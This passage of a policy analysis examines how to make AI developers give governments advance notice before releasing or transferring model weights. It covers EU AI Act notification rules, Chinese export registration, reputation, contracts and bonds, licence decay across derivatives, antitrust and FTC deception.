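The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a notification duty that starts with the training of a model. The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the Chinese threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models exceed the EU threshold but not China's.

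Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers explained that early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because the required safety measures may be harder to carry out after release.

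Suppose a developer decides on 1 January to start a training run that will exceed the threshold, and publishes the weights on 1 June. It must notify the Commission by 15 January, four and a half months before the release, which is far more warning than Z.ai gave with GLM-5.3. But if the developer discovers only on 25 May that extra training has taken the model over the threshold, the two-week limit ends on 8 June, a week after the release. Waiting that long is risky for the developer because the Act also requires it to notify without delay, but the Act does not forbid publishing the weights before giving notice.

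The notification also concerns the model's classification, and the developer does not have to say when or how it will release the model. The Commission may therefore learn that a powerful model is coming without knowing whether the developer will publish its weights, sell hosted access or keep it for internal use. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not include release dates either.

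Open-weight models are not exempt from this duty. The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must also comply if they put a model on the EU market, which can include offering it as a free download. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can avoid this duty by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes responsible for complying instead. The exclusion would do little to protect Europeans, because an attacker can use the weights from anywhere.

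### The Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they have done so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, adds a reporting duty that is closer to notice of a release. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it places the model on the market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the risks the developer found, the safeguards it chose and the versions it plans to offer.

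A signatory can therefore deliver the report on launch day, as under California's SB 53. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report at launch. The signatory must finish its own risk assessment before launch, but the AI Office is not guaranteed time to read it before then.

The definition of market placement creates another gap. Under the Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. If it offers hosted access in March and publishes the weights in June, the first report is due in March. That report could give the AI Office three months' warning if it mentions the planned release of the weights. But the developer may decide to release them only after filing the report, and publishing the weights is not a new placement on the market. Signatories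 must update a report when they have reason to think their argument for the model's safety no longer holds, and publishing the weights would often be such a reason. However, this duty depends on the developer's judgement of risk and does not apply automatically to every release of weights.

The Code is stricter about theft. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, which is close to the three days in the illustrative clause. They must report it even if no one has been hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only once someone has been.

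Few of the developers most likely to publish frontier weights have accepted these duties. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and no Chinese company was on the list of signatories the Commission published the following month. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act and show by other means that they assess and reduce risks, but they do not have to follow the Code's timetable for reports.

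### EU fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the Act, including by failing to notify it of a systemic-risk model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines is not by itself grounds for a fine, but it could weaken a signatory's claim that it complies with the Act.

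The fines are probably large enough to enforce the notification duty. Notifying the Commission does not delay a model's release, so a developer gains little from keeping quiet except less scrutiny. A standstill would be harder to enforce with the same maximum fine. In the earlier example, where breaking the commitment was worth 50 million and the chance of punishment was 90%, the fine had to be at least 36 million. Treating euros and dollars as equal, 3% of turnover reaches that amount only if turnover is at least 1.2 billion. A company with turnover below 500 million risks a fine of at most 15 million, so it might publish early and pay the fine.

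The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This threat is serious for a hosted service but much weaker once the weights are public.

Under Article 52, providers notify the Commission that a powerful model exists or soon will. Under the Code, they report on its safety at the time of launch. Neither EU duty requires notice of a release of weights as such. China's interim duty comes closer because it applies to the transfer of the weights themselves. The table compares the duties, with China's proposed rules in a separate row.

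| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Standstill | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim registration, in force | Exporting a listed technology, apparently including open release of covered weights | MOFCOM | Before export | None stated | None stated in MOFCOM's explanation |
| China: licensing, proposed | Exporting restricted technology | Commerce authorities | Before export; automatic licence proposed for open release | Until the licence arrives, which could be at once for open release | Confiscation and a fine of one to five times illegal income; possible prosecution |
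| EU: notification under Article 52 | Meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or learning that a model will | European Commission | Without delay, at most two weeks | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: Model Report under the Code | First placing a systemic-risk model on the EU market | AI Office | By launch; full report up to 15 business days later in some cases | None after the report | None for breaking the Code itself; the same fines if the developer breaks the Act |

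## Can reputation enforce notice?

Reputation may help explain why Z.ai kept its unenforceable promise to wait before publishing GLM-5.3. Reputation works only if the developer's promise is public and specific enough to break, and if others can see a breach. Some of them must also care enough to respond, for example by buying from a competitor, turning down a job, selling shares or ending a government contract.

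Without a fine, the earlier compliance condition becomes pR ≥ G, so the expected loss of cooperation alone must at least equal the gain from a breach. A false public promise may also create legal liability, but that is enforcement by a court rather than by reputation.

### What outsiders can check

A promise of 30 days' notice is easier to check than most promises about AI safety because it only requires comparing the date of the notice with the date of the release. Everyone can see when weights appear on a public website, and when the developer gave notice if it announced the release publicly. If it tells only a government, the public has to rely on that government to report a late notice, and the government may not want to quarrel with a company it depends on. The illustrative clause keeps a notice confidential only until the release, so the government could publish the date of each notice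 afterwards.

| Part of the promise | Open release | Private transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice on time | Anyone can check a public notice; only the notified party can check a confidential one | Only the notified party can check, and only if it learns of the transfer |
| Waiting until the period ends | Anyone can check | Only insiders, the new holder of the weights or an auditor can check |
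| Reporting test results accurately | Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the tests after the release | Only the new holder can repeat the tests |

The last row matters because a developer might understate a model's capabilities to keep it below the threshold for notice. If the weights are open, independent testers would probably expose this within weeks, as CAISI took 20 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.3. The exposure would still embarrass the developer, though it would come too late to help defenders.

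Outsiders can check none of this for promises made under the White House's unpublished review framework.

### Who would respond to a breach?

Skilled staff are scarce, so they may have more influence than customers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. A developer known for giving notice might attract recruits in the same way, and competitors might then start giving notice too.

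Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The mechanism also rewards good practice more than it punishes a breach, because employees risk almost nothing by praising a practice while changing jobs but could lose a great deal by resigning over a late notice.

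Staff at AI companies care about safety, and in July 2026 a group of them signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. But Fortune (2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They wanted outside support for a later slowdown, which suggests that they did not expect pressure from staff to be enough.

Investors could encourage a company to give notice or discourage it. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering by the time it made its September pledges, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid a scandal but also to launch products quickly. Customers who build on open weights may welcome an early release, as Miqu's users did.

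### The 2023 White House commitments

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from a study of eight commitments that companies made to the White House, most of them in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations, and scored all 16 companies that signed. A company got a point only if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

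The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This fits the idea that prominent companies have more reputation to protect. But they also have more staff to write documents, and they may have followed these practices before they promised to.

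Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The three indicators measure whether a company describes its security for weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, scoring 0% in one place and 100% in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

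These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing, since describing its defences might help thieves. The researchers accept this but note that each indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably reveal more without much risk. Disclosure still matters almost as much as conduct for reputation, because customers cannot reward security they never hear about, or punish a failure if they cannot tell whether a company's security is weak or just undisclosed.

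None of the three indicators concerns notice before a release or transfer. The closest indicator elsewhere in the study is about sharing non-public information with the government, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on vague wording. Nobody can say exactly when a company has done enough to "protect children". A notice commitment with a fixed number of days avoids this problem, but compliance scores could still be misleadingly high, as they were for the watermarking commitment. Companies averaged 92% on it, partly because those with no audio or image models automatically got full marks. Similarly, a company that never lets its weights leave its servers would have a perfect record of giving notice.

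### Two promises under pressure

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows what can happen when a promise has no deadline. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. But as Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, it launched this model without a model card, the document that normally contains such information. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the launch.

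Anyone could see that the model card was missing, but Google could argue that it had not broken its commitment. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge. There is no clear evidence that Google lost customers or staff as a result. Users had good reason to stay, because the model beat its leading competitors on some benchmarks.

A developer could make the same argument about weights by calling an early upload a "research preview". A notice commitment should therefore cover any publication of the weights, whatever the developer calls it. Late notice would also do more damage than a late model card. The card still informs readers, but a notice that arrives three weeks after the weights gives defenders no time to prepare.

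Anthropic openly dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy requires as models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

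Ayobami had warned in April 2025 that an earlier version of the policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without proper ones. He found this commercially understandable but thought that competing companies should not make such decisions themselves. Anthropic itself had said in a statement on its website after the February 2025 Paris AI summit that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans.

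The revision brought criticism, but any commercial harm is hard to find. Seven months later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI were publicly supporting Amodei's proposal to slow down. This suggests that a company with a good general reputation can withdraw one promise without losing much, although Anthropic might have had even more customers and recruits if it had kept the pledge.

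A commitment to give notice is seriously weakened if the developer can revise it at any time. The developer could withdraw the commitment on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday without technically breaking its word. One remedy would be for the developer to promise 90 days' notice of any change to the commitment and to keep the old terms for every model already in training. It could still ignore those terms, but everyone would then see that it had broken its commitment rather than updated a policy.

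### The September pledges and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models, including during training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

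On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a request that companies monitor their models "during training and deployment".

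Neither these four layers nor the three steps of Amodei's plan require a company to give notice before it releases or transfers weights. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for stronger protection against model theft, which is the closest he comes to such a requirement.

The accord is not legally binding, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so outsiders will find it hard to compare the companies. Amodei's and Altman's pledges also depend on reputation, but they are more specific, and their results are already visible.

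Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its results (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

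OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single training run. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, which is less demanding than the pledge. Reputation seems to have got evaluators into both companies without a law, but it did not make OpenAI keep the stronger of its two promises.

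Evaluators inside a company could make private transfers of weights much harder to hide, but the present agreements are not designed for this. METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data or legally privileged information, which might contain evidence of a transfer to a customer. An OpenAI employee might tell an evaluator about a secret transfer, but Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least say that OpenAI refused.

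A notice commitment could close this gap by letting evaluators inspect a record of every copy of the weights that leaves the company and publish the date on which any copy left without notice. The evaluators would need some protection, because companies currently choose their own evaluators, and one that wants to be invited back may hesitate to report a breach.

### Where reputation is strong and where it fails

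Reputation works best on a developer that regularly publishes weights under its own name and expects to keep doing so. Suppose trust adds $15 million to the value of each release because partners test the model early and customers adopt it sooner. A developer planning four more releases would lose $60 million by breaking its word, slightly more than the $56 million needed in the earlier example when the chance of punishment was 90%. A developer planning only one more would lose $15 million, so it would publish early.

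Large companies also have other business at stake, such as government contracts and hosted services. For them, a public promise with a fixed notice period may be enough for most open releases, because the gain from publishing a few weeks early is usually modest. It is less likely to work if they expect the notified government to block the release.

Reputation fails most clearly when transfers are secret. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of punishment, only a loss of $250 million would deter the developer. Few companies could lose that much over a single late notice.

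A new company has little reputation to lose. It may want to build one if it hopes to sell to banks or governments, but releasing a striking model early could bring it more attention than years of giving notice on time. A company about to close has no later releases to protect. If it is being taken over, concern for the buyer's reputation may deter a breach, but only if the public would blame the buyer.

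## Can contracts and licences enforce notice?

Contracts can hold some developers to their commitments when concern for reputation would not. A company that is about to close has no reputation to protect, but it can still lose money it deposited when it signed. A secret transfer does not harm a developer's reputation, but an auditor with a right to inspect the developer's records might discover the transfer. Contracts are much weaker against people who obtain the weights without signing anything.

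### From promise to contract

A pledge on a company's website is usually not a contract. Under American and English law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return (called "consideration"), and the public gives a developer nothing for its pledge. In England, a developer could instead sign a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it, but that reliance has to be shown. A hospital, for example, would have to show that it put off repairs because it expected 30 days' warning. It is simpler to arrange an exchange, in which a government could help secure the developer's servers in return for the commitment to give notice.

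The terms must also be definite enough for a court to apply, and even a release date can be unclear. Most accounts say Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model, but Cornelißen gives 25 August in an article on the licence. If the earlier date is right, Z.ai released the weights three days before its promised wait ended. Nobody could sue over that, but under a contract the company's liability would depend on which date was right. A contract should therefore define publication, for instance as the moment when outsiders can first download the weights.

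### Who could sue?

A government is the obvious party to contract with the developer because it can use the notice and can afford to sue. But it may decide not to enforce the contract if it depends on the developer for other work.

A rival developer has a stronger motive, since it can lose customers to an early release. It also watches its competitors' releases closely, but contracts between rivals raise antitrust problems. A large customer could ask for notice in its purchase contract, perhaps because publication would give its own competitors the same model. If the developer broke that promise, the customer might prefer a discount to a lawsuit. A cloud host could make notice a condition of service and might detect an unusually large transfer from its servers, but few companies want to sue their customers, and the developer is one.

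The contract can also let someone who does not sign it enforce a term. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows this if the contract expressly gives the outsider that right, and American courts allow something similar for people the parties intended to benefit. A developer and a government could therefore give an independent security body its own right to sue, which it could use even if the government did not sue. A hospital that suffers an attack would probably have no claim unless the contract named it or a group it belonged to.

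### Adding terms to the clause

The illustrative clause already includes a standstill. The terms below, which are also illustrative, make it easier to enforce.

> The standstill begins when the Notified Party receives a complete notice. The Developer publishes weights when anyone can first download them without its approval. The Developer shall keep a record of every copy of the weights and of everyone who can read one. An independent auditor may inspect the record and the Developer's servers twice a year, and within two days if the Notified Party gives a good reason to suspect a breach. A recipient shall not pass the weights, or any altered, compressed or merged version of them, to anyone else. The recipient makes this promise to the Notified Party as well as to the Developer, and either may enforce it. The courts of England may order the Developer or a recipient to stop a release or transfer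 that would break this clause. An arbitrator in London shall decide disputes about money. If the Developer publishes the weights before the standstill ends, the escrow agent shall pay out the Bond at once. For any other breach by the Developer, the agent shall pay when the arbitrator finds one.

The ban on onward transfer is stricter than the original clause, which let a recipient pass the weights on after giving notice. A customer that wanted its contractor to have a copy would have to ask the developer to supply one. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the chain of holders short and gives the Notified Party a direct claim against each of them. The ban mentions altered versions because the law on them is unclear. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which examines a set of Kurdish speech models, points out that no court has settled what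 counts as a derivative of model weights. It is arguable whether even a copy that stores the numbers less precisely is a derivative.

Arbitration is useful when the parties come from different countries, because courts in more than 170 countries, including China and the United States, generally enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Arbitrators may be too slow to stop a release planned for the next day, so the clause leaves urgent orders to a court. However, a Chinese developer might ignore an English injunction, and a Chinese court might not enforce it.

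### Injunctions and damages

An injunction is the most useful remedy because it can take effect while the weights are still secret. Before granting one early in a case, an American court considers whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more from the decision, and the public interest. The second factor strongly favours a claimant facing an imminent release of weights. A court can issue a temporary order within a day, but only if the Notified Party learns of the plan in time to ask for one.

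A developer might object that the order is an unlawful prior restraint, but having signed the commitment weakens that argument. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had promised to submit his writing about the agency for review before publication, then published a book without doing so. The Supreme Court enforced the promise even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. It made him hand over his profits because the government's losses were too hard to measure and token damages would not deter anyone. Courts might treat a developer differently because, unlike the officer, it does not hold a position of trust. Taking the profits would also achieve little if the developer gave its weights away.

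Ordinary damages are a poor remedy. They aim to put the claimant where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise, and they usually cover only the claimant's own losses. Suppose early publication costs the government $3 million in emergency work, and hospitals and companies $500 million. The government could recover about $3 million, far less than the $50 million the developer gained in the earlier example.

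The parties can avoid arguments about losses by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach. US courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. A sum meant to punish is an unenforceable penalty.

English law has been more willing to enforce agreed sums for breach of contract since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015). The test is whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In the same judgment, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The overstay caused the operator no direct loss, but the operator had a legitimate interest in making spaces available to other drivers. A government's interest in preparing for a dangerous model seems at least as strong, which is a good reason to choose English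 law for a notice contract.

### How large should a bond be?

A bond works even if the developer later runs out of money, because the developer has already paid it. The bond replaces the penalty, F, in the compliance condition, so it must be at least G/p − R, the gain divided by the chance of punishment, minus the value of lost cooperation. In the earlier example, the minimum bond is $36 million at a 90% chance of punishment, or $230 million at the 20% chance assumed for a secret transfer.

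The added terms could reduce the second figure. Suppose audits raise the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, and strict payment rules raise the chance that someone acts on a breach from 50% to 95%. If the chance of attribution stays at 80%, the chance of punishment is about 61%, and a bond of about $62 million is enough. These percentages are assumptions, but they suggest that spending on audits could greatly reduce the amount the developer has to deposit.

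The developer gets the bond back if it keeps its word, so the bond costs it the extra return the money could have earned outside escrow. If the escrow account pays 4% and the developer could earn 10% in its own business, a $36 million bond costs it about $2.2 million a year, and a $230 million bond about $13.8 million. For an open release, the agent can return the money soon after the weights come out on time. For private transfers, the agent has to keep the bond for as long as a hidden breach might come to light.

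A developer could pay an insurer to guarantee the bond instead. If the insurer had to pay out, it would normally try to recover the money from the developer, but a bankrupt developer could not repay it. A failing firm would then risk little more than the premium, which is the problem the bond was meant to solve. Insurers could prevent this by demanding collateral.

A bank is a sensible escrow agent. A developer that held its own bond could spend the money, and a Notified Party that held the bond or received the payment might be too quick to allege a breach. A forfeited bond would be better paid into a fund for people who repair the affected software. For an early open release, the auditor only has to compare two dates and send the bank a certificate. Secret transfers involve disputed evidence, so an arbitrator should decide those cases.

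The rule against penalties still applies if the contract calls the sum a bond. English courts developed the rule to protect people who had signed bonds for much more than they owed. An American court might well object to a bond based on the developer's gain instead of the harm, so the contract should record an estimate of the losses that early publication would cause. A court would be more likely to enforce a bond that a statute required.

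### People who never signed

A contract usually binds only the people who make it. The thousands of people who could download LLaMA after the leak had made no agreement with Meta. The Notified Party could sue a recipient that leaked its copy, if it could prove where the copy came from, but usually not the people who downloaded it later. However, someone who knowingly persuades a recipient to break its contract may be liable. Someone who acquires weights knowing that another person took them improperly may also be liable under trade-secret law, though trade-secret protection largely disappears once the weights are public.

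The sale of a company is easier to deal with. If a buyer acquires the developer's shares, the contract still binds the developer. If the buyer acquires only the weights, it generally takes on only the contracts it accepts, so the developer must make accepting the notice commitment a condition of sale. A bankrupt developer may be able to abandon the contract and leave the Notified Party with a claim against a company that has no assets, so a bond would help.

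A copyright owner can normally sue anyone who copies its work without permission, even someone with whom it has no contract. Open-source software licences depend on this. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects model weights. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process produces weights, and they are probably too functional to qualify anyway. A developer could claim that its weights are a protected database of training material, but developers tend to argue in court that their models rarely or never store such material.

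Even where copyright exists, the owner can use it to enforce only conditions tied to permission to copy. The owner must rely on contract law for a licence's other promises, and Henderson and Lemley think that in many cases the developer has no valid contract with the person it wants to sue. They add that Meta eventually dropped its takedown requests for LLaMA as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use.

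The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, cited in *Beyond the Binary*, suggests that such rules may achieve little. News reports in 2024 said that researchers linked to the military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. A lawsuit would have faced several obstacles, including finding a court with power over the researchers and proving that Meta had lost anything.

Contracts may still influence third parties who want to stay within the law, though not criminals. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* advises companies to check the licensing history of any weights they get through an intermediary. A bank that followed this advice would probably avoid a leaked copy, which makes leaked weights less valuable.

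### How licence terms disappear

Licence terms are also easy to lose as people build on each other's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected data on 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between a model and one made from it, for example by fine-tuning, compressing or merging. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and looked for such restrictions in 133,812 of their descendants. A program classified the licences, with about 95% accuracy on a test set of 200.

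The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.3 steps away from the original. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public record was good enough to assess a descendant's licence status, and found that it was for only 38% of models after one step. That share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share falls below 20% there. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since most models already lack adequate records after one step.

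Licence terms seem to persist better in software. Xu and colleagues compared the models with PyPI, a library of Python packages with machine-readable lists of their dependencies. When they started from packages with strict licences, an index of strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth.

In the researchers' simulations, having the platform pass a parent model's licence on to its descendants did not move the horizon when enforcement was below 50%, because many chains have no stated licence to pass on. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, moved the horizon to an average of about 20 steps at 75% enforcement, with results ranging from eight to more than 30.

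The study measures what outsiders can see, and a restriction may still apply legally when they can no longer see it. It also covers public models with use restrictions, whereas a private transfer usually involves signed contracts that both sides keep. But if each new holder had to pass on a duty to give notice, some would probably forget or choose not to. The added terms avoid this by banning onward transfer and requiring every recipient to make its promise directly to the Notified Party.

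Some developers avoid restrictions altogether. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says its developers chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, partly because special terms burden responsible users, while people who intend misuse may ignore them. A developer that wanted recipients to give notice could not simply add that duty to Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says the licence grants rights too broadly to allow limits on use.

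### The safety review in GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai took a narrower approach with GLM-5.3. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a licence term that requires a company running a "Model as a Service" business to pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially, if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Cornelißen explains that the term covers companies that let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over it. It excludes products that build the model into particular features, and services that only forward requests to another host. For everyone else, the licence is close to the permissive MIT licence Z.ai used for earlier versions.

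This term is more enforceable than a general ban on misuse. Large cloud companies advertise the models they host, so Z.ai would probably notice a breach, and they can afford to pay damages. But they are also the users least likely to launch a cyberattack. Z.ai decides what the review involves, and Brand and Lambert note that the English text does not define "affiliates", although the corresponding Chinese term has a legal definition. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash comes under the plain MIT licence, with no review. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash, compared with 94,403 of the full model.

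A similar term could require large hosts to notify a government before they publish a modified version, although Z.ai's licence does not. It could not make Z.ai itself give notice, because a licence sets conditions for the people who receive the weights, and the developer decides when to release them.

### A benefit the developer could lose

The government could offer the developer something valuable and withdraw it if the developer breaks its commitment. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a similar exchange, which would tie antitrust protection to scheduled open releases. American AI companies have asked Congress for this protection, known as a safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against threats such as model theft. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, named in the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* as having written the proposal, accept that few models may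 be suitable for release. A model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and its release must not threaten the developer's intellectual property.

They do not propose a notice commitment, so applying the idea to notice is an inference. Congress could limit antitrust protection to companies that give 30 days' notice before every release or private transfer, and suspend it for any company that does not. The government could still withdraw this protection after the weights are published, when it could no longer withdraw access to them. This approach would also involve no agreed sum that a court could reject as a penalty.

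Suppose the protection is worth $10 million a year to a developer and a breach would suspend it for five years. Ignoring interest, the developer would lose $50 million in protection, plus the $20 million in cooperation from the earlier example. At a 90% chance of punishment, its expected loss would be $63 million, which outweighs a $50 million gain even without a bond.

This would have little effect on a start-up that doesn't want to cooperate with competitors, or on most foreign developers. Officials might hesitate to suspend a large company's protection because doing so could interrupt security work that its partners need. Congress might not offer the protection at all. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned Amodei's request for a narrow waiver because it could strengthen the largest developers.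 They might accept a waiver more readily if those developers had to give the public something in return.

### Agreements between rivals

Without a safe harbour, developers have to be careful about promising one another notice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. When an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm warns that a court might see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

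Holland & Knight's argument concerns the pace of development, but it could also apply to a standstill. If the leading open-weight developers promised each other to wait 30 days before publishing, customers would get new models later, and a court might treat that as a limit on output. An agreement only to exchange notices would not delay releases, but rivals that privately knew each other's launch dates could use them to avoid competing.

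A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between developers under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Developers would have a better case if their agreement was part of a joint testing programme and lasted no longer than the tests required.

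It is much safer for each developer to make a separate promise to a government. Holland & Knight similarly points out that Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside companies does not require competitors to coordinate. But the government should not pass one developer's confidential launch dates to others, because that could revive the concern about coordination.

Companies have had little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, US agencies withdrew their guidelines on it in December 2024. They asked for comments on new guidelines in 2026 but had not issued any when the article appeared, after comments closed in May. Just Security says this has left the law too unclear for company lawyers to let security researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Developers that wanted a mutual notice agreement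 could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter would not prevent private lawsuits.

### When a broken promise is deception

A public promise can create legal liability even if it is not a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which broadly means statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. The FTC would have a fairly clear case against a developer that advertised 30 days' notice but secretly transferred weights without it, if customers had chosen its products partly because of that promise. A bank that wanted its AI supplier to keep model weights secure might have done so, but most chatbot users would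 not have.

The case is harder if the developer meant what it said and later changed its mind. The FTC might also struggle to impose a large fine, because for a first offence of this kind it usually obtains an order to stop and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019, for example, followed allegations that the company had broken an earlier privacy order.

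A statute could make the penalty available immediately. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a bill drafted by Ball (2025), would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including their plans for staged access to models. Failing to publish one would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the FTC could seek civil penalties. The bill is only a proposal, and its duty is to publish the framework, so a developer that published a notice period and then ignored it might not break that duty.

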